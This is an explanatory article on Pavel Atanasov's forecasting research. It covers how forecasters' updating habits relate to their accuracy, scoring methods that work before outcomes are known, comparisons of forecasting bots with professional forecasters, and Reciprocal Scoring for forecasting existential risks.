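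The project used survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for this problem. In the invented example, a trial has an 80% chance of not advancing in the first year. If it hasn't advanced by then, it has a 40 in 50 chance, also 80%, of not advancing in the second. The chance of advancing within two years is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. This works only if the recent trials resemble the older ones, which was doubtful in a pandemic, when companies and regulators were moving unusually fast.

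The project led to *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction*, a 21-page working paper by Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues (2022). Its library record and the award abstracts don't include scores, so they don't show whether the people or the algorithm chose better reference classes.

### Machine forecasting since 2021

Atanasov discussed the strengths and weaknesses of machine forecasting in an April 2021 Global Guessing podcast, *Pavel Atanasov on Good Judgement Project, Markets vs Polls, Machine Forecasting*. The published notes list the topic but not his answers. They describe Human Forest as a way to meet goals that both algorithms and human forecasters can fall short of.

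SAGE's models extended a series of numbers, whereas today's forecasting bots use language models that search the news and reason in words, so they can attempt almost any question a person can. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), on a scale where zero means the teams are equal and negative numbers favour the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. The professionals' narrow lead in 2026 was not statistically significant, although nine of the ten still beat every individual bot. The tournament closed to new forecasts in April, so it doesn't cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

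## How does he identify good forecasters, and what if the answer is decades away?

The surest way to find good forecasters is to score a lot of their forecasts, but this is slow. The GJP chose its superforecasters at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each. A company that hires an analyst in January can't wait until October to find out whether to listen to her, and some questions won't have an answer for decades. Atanasov has worked on both problems, looking for signs of skill that appear before the scores do and for ways to score forecasts that nobody can check yet.

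### How good forecasters change their minds

One early sign of skill is how people revise their forecasts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 GJP volunteers who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions over four years. Jens Witkowski, of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, had already worked with Atanasov on scoring rules.

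The researchers measured three habits: update frequency, the average size of changes, and confirmation rate. In their example, a forecaster estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She enters 25%, later 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. Her update frequency is three, because they counted her first forecast and both changes but not the repeat. Her changes were 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28. One of her four entries repeated the one before, so her confirmation rate is 25%.

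The average volunteer made only two forecasts per question and changed her estimate by 20 points. The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of her questions and her accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a few questions couldn't create a false link between habits and accuracy. They split the volunteers at the median for how often they updated and at the median for how large their updates were.

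| Updating pattern | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

The frequency and size of updates were about equally important. In the researchers' model, an untrained forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. Someone who moved by 10 points instead of 20 scored 0.33, and someone who moved by 31 points scored 0.39. After joining their elite teams, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average.

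These habits were also very stable. The correlation between the two halves of a person's questions was 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. An organiser can observe these habits before any question closes, which makes them useful for judging newcomers. They are much less useful once past accuracy is known. When the researchers added past accuracy to the model, the effect of update size fell by about three-quarters.

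### Should forecasters make smaller updates?

Forecasters probably wouldn't become more accurate by making smaller changes to their forecasts. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes made final forecasts up to 4% worse, and enlarging the changes by 20 to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. About 65% of people would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

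But another test suggests that people changed their forecasts too much. The economists Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, because if she could, she would already have changed it. If she starts at p, the squares of all her changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer arrives, should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a first forecast of 25%, that is 0.19. In the Assad example, the squares of the forecaster's changes add up to 0.18 if Assad stays and 1.00 if he goes.

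One question isn't enough to judge by, but across many questions, the volunteers' totals were too high. Only those who made small changes had totals that were about right. The two tests don't have to conflict, because someone whose forecasts swing back and forth with the headlines can move them too much overall and still end up short of where the evidence points.

The GJP assigned its training at random, which allows a partial test of whether smaller changes to forecasts improve accuracy. Trained forecasters were more accurate and made changes that were 12% smaller. The researchers estimated that the smaller changes accounted for 29% of the training's benefit (95% confidence interval 9% to 55%). But the project did not randomise the size of the changes, so they may simply be a by-product of better first forecasts. The training taught people to start from historical frequencies, which should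 improve a first forecast and leave less to correct.

In his 2020 *Scientific American* essay, Atanasov explained the findings with Aesop's tortoise and hare. Frequent updaters were the tortoise. They were hard-working, knowledgeable, open-minded, and more accurate over time. People who updated in small steps were the hare. They didn't work especially hard, but they did well on reasoning tests and made unusually good first forecasts. The best forecasters combined the strengths of both. He advised readers to average conflicting evidence, such as two polls with different leaders, and to check how often similar events have happened before.

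He was less careful about the third habit, writing that people who often confirmed their earlier forecasts were generally inaccurate. In the study, the correlation between confirming and accuracy was close to zero, and confirming was linked to slightly lower accuracy only after the researchers adjusted for the other habits.

Small updates may also be an unreliable sign of skill when a single piece of news can change the odds sharply. Atanasov and colleagues mention professional sports and clinical trials as possible exceptions. For example, a forecaster who changes a forecast by only ten percentage points after a drug fails its main trial is probably making a mistake.

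### Other signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill. They sorted them into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- accuracy on questions that have closed
- closeness to other people's forecasts
- behaviour, such as updating
- psychological tests, such as tests of reasoning
- expertise, including qualifications and media appearances.

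Psychological tests predict accuracy less well than a track record, but organisers can give them before anyone has made a forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that all of these links are correlations, so they are more useful to people choosing forecasters than to forecasters trying to improve. Some of these signals would also be easy to fake. For example, if the GJP had paid its volunteers for updating, they could have changed a forecast from 60% to 61% every morning.

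A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so closeness to the crowd is a sign of skill. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to score people before the outcome is known. A person's proxy score is 2(p − c)², where p is her forecast and c is the crowd's, and lower scores are better. When the crowd's forecast is 70%, someone at 80% scores 0.02 and someone at 40% scores 0.18.

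If the crowd's probability is right, the proxy score ranks forecasters as their Brier scores would on average, for the same reason that forecasters expect their best Brier score when they report what they believe. But if the crowd is wrong, a forecaster who correctly disagrees with it gets a bad score.

Contribution scores can give credit to such a person. They measure how much the crowd's accuracy falls when the organisers leave someone out. If 19 people give the same forecast for the same reason and a twentieth has separate information, removing one of the 19 hardly affects accuracy, but removing the twentieth might. However, contribution scores can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which brings back the delay.

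Atanasov has continued to work on this delay with Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their 2023 working paper, *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, presents a scoring method for finding skilled forecasters sooner.

Himmelstein has since led the development of a much shorter test, which takes an hour. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) reports that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A former GJP participant estimates, in a newsletter post also titled *The forecasting proficiency test*, that distinguishing skill from luck otherwise takes about 100 questions. The 75% is surprisingly high, because in the 2020 study, accuracy on half of a person's questions explained only about 56% of the variance in her accuracy on the other half. The two teams may have measured accuracy differently,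 so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Forecasting threats to humanity

Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger and colleagues, including Atanasov, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to these risks. If the outcome is decades away, forecasters get no feedback and organisers can't tell whom to trust. Policymakers also want to know what a policy would do, but nobody can observe the world both with and without it.

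The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance scores 1.996 on the 0 to 2 scale, and someone who gave it 1 in 100,000 scores 1.99996. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same two people would score −6.9 and −11.5, where closer to zero is better. Anyone who called the disaster impossible would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

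Some researchers want to penalize forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues disagree. They want forecasters to give honest probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be.

Their main proposal is Reciprocal Scoring. The organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median forecast of the other. A team can find out within days how well it predicted the other team's 25-year forecast. The risk is that people will agree on a convenient answer instead of looking for the right one.

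Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all find 100 million in a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Once they have agreed on any of these numbers, none of them gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the modelling regardless, and they expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

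To make this more likely in practice, the organisers would recruit superforecasters with reputations to protect, keep team members anonymous and monitor their discussions.

The weak point is the expectation that careful people will reach the same answer. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster puts a weight α on being right and a weight π, which grows with the prize, on matching the others. Her best forecast is

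(α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from the others) / (α + π).

If she expects the others to agree with her, she reports her own estimate. But if she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives matching them three times as much weight as reporting her own view, she will report (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%. A larger prize encourages her to work harder, but also to move her report towards a consensus she believes is wrong.

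An earlier experiment by Karger, Tetlock and others, without Atanasov, provides some evidence that the method works. People who had to predict other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) includes a good criticism of this experiment. The participants, recruited online, had to predict the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. They may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case their best strategy was to research the answer. Two expert teams predicting each other's forecasts are in a different position, and may also be better at colluding.

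### Better questions, explanations and policies

Karger and colleagues also want to score people for asking good questions. A team would build a "conditional tree", which starts with events in the next few years and branches towards a distant catastrophe. An early question is good if its answer would change people's minds about the catastrophe. The proposed measure, the Evidence Ratio, is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical disagreement within a branch.

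Suppose forecasters would put the risk of nuclear war at 12% if a certain treaty collapses and at 4% if it survives, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each case. The difference of 8 points divided by the standard deviation of 2 gives a ratio of 4. The ratio should be close to zero for a question about who will win the World Series.

The formula leaves out how likely the early event is. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would change almost everyone's forecast, but it is so improbable that asking about it is rarely informative. The authors therefore tell teams to look for events that are reasonably likely and revealing.

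To score explanations, they propose a tournament in which teams try to persuade each other. An explanation earns credit if it moves the other team's forecasts closer to what happens. If it moves a forecast from 30% to 50% and the event occurs, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation gains 0.24. If the event doesn't occur, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the explanation loses 0.16. This should discourage persuasive but wrong arguments, but it works only for questions that will close soon.

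For policies, each team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without a given measure, and predict the other team's estimates. The teams would assume that governments adopt the measure immediately. Otherwise, a carbon tax could look useless just because forecasters expect politicians to pass it too late.

The difference between the two probabilities is the policy's benefit, which policymakers can compare with its cost. In one of the paper's examples, a $1 million policy reduces risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and a $1 billion policy by 5%. The cheapest policy reduces risk the most per dollar, but a government that can spend $100 million on a single policy should choose the one that reduces risk by 2%.

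Karger and colleagues suggest that all these methods together might cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, compared with 8% under ordinary expert advice. They describe the numbers as guesswork. They calculate that the extra 2.3-point reduction would save 23 million lives in expectation if a billion were at stake. But almost any improvement looks large when multiplied by a billion, so the calculation isn't evidence that the methods would work.

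### Is agreement evidence of truth?

The main objection to Reciprocal Scoring is that two teams can agree because they share the same mistake. The authors accept this, writing that convergence is "no guarantee of truth". They reply that organisers should treat predictions of other people's judgments as a "silver standard" and trust them only when they prove useful in other ways, such as by predicting real events. They would pair long-run questions with short-run ones, and give the forecasts and explanations that had done best so far to the teams that judge policies.

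This is a reasonable answer for questions that close within a few years. It is weaker for policies, as the authors admit, because no outcome will ever settle what would have happened without the policy. It also assumes that people who are good at short-run forecasts are good at long-run ones, though the authors try to rely on this as little as possible. They suggest that forecasts five to ten years ahead may be the most useful, and they expect the best contributors to be those who keep revising short-range forecasts, much like the accurate forecasters in the 2020 study.

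The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later tested some of these ideas by having specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*; Atanasov was not an author. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

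The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. This is a problem for the 2022 plan, because if two camps expect much the same things over the next few years, the early results can't show which is right about the following decades. The worried group also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

Atanasov doesn't appear to have published a personal forecast of the danger from AI. The 2022 paper includes a sample tree in which the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on earlier events, but those numbers only illustrate the method.
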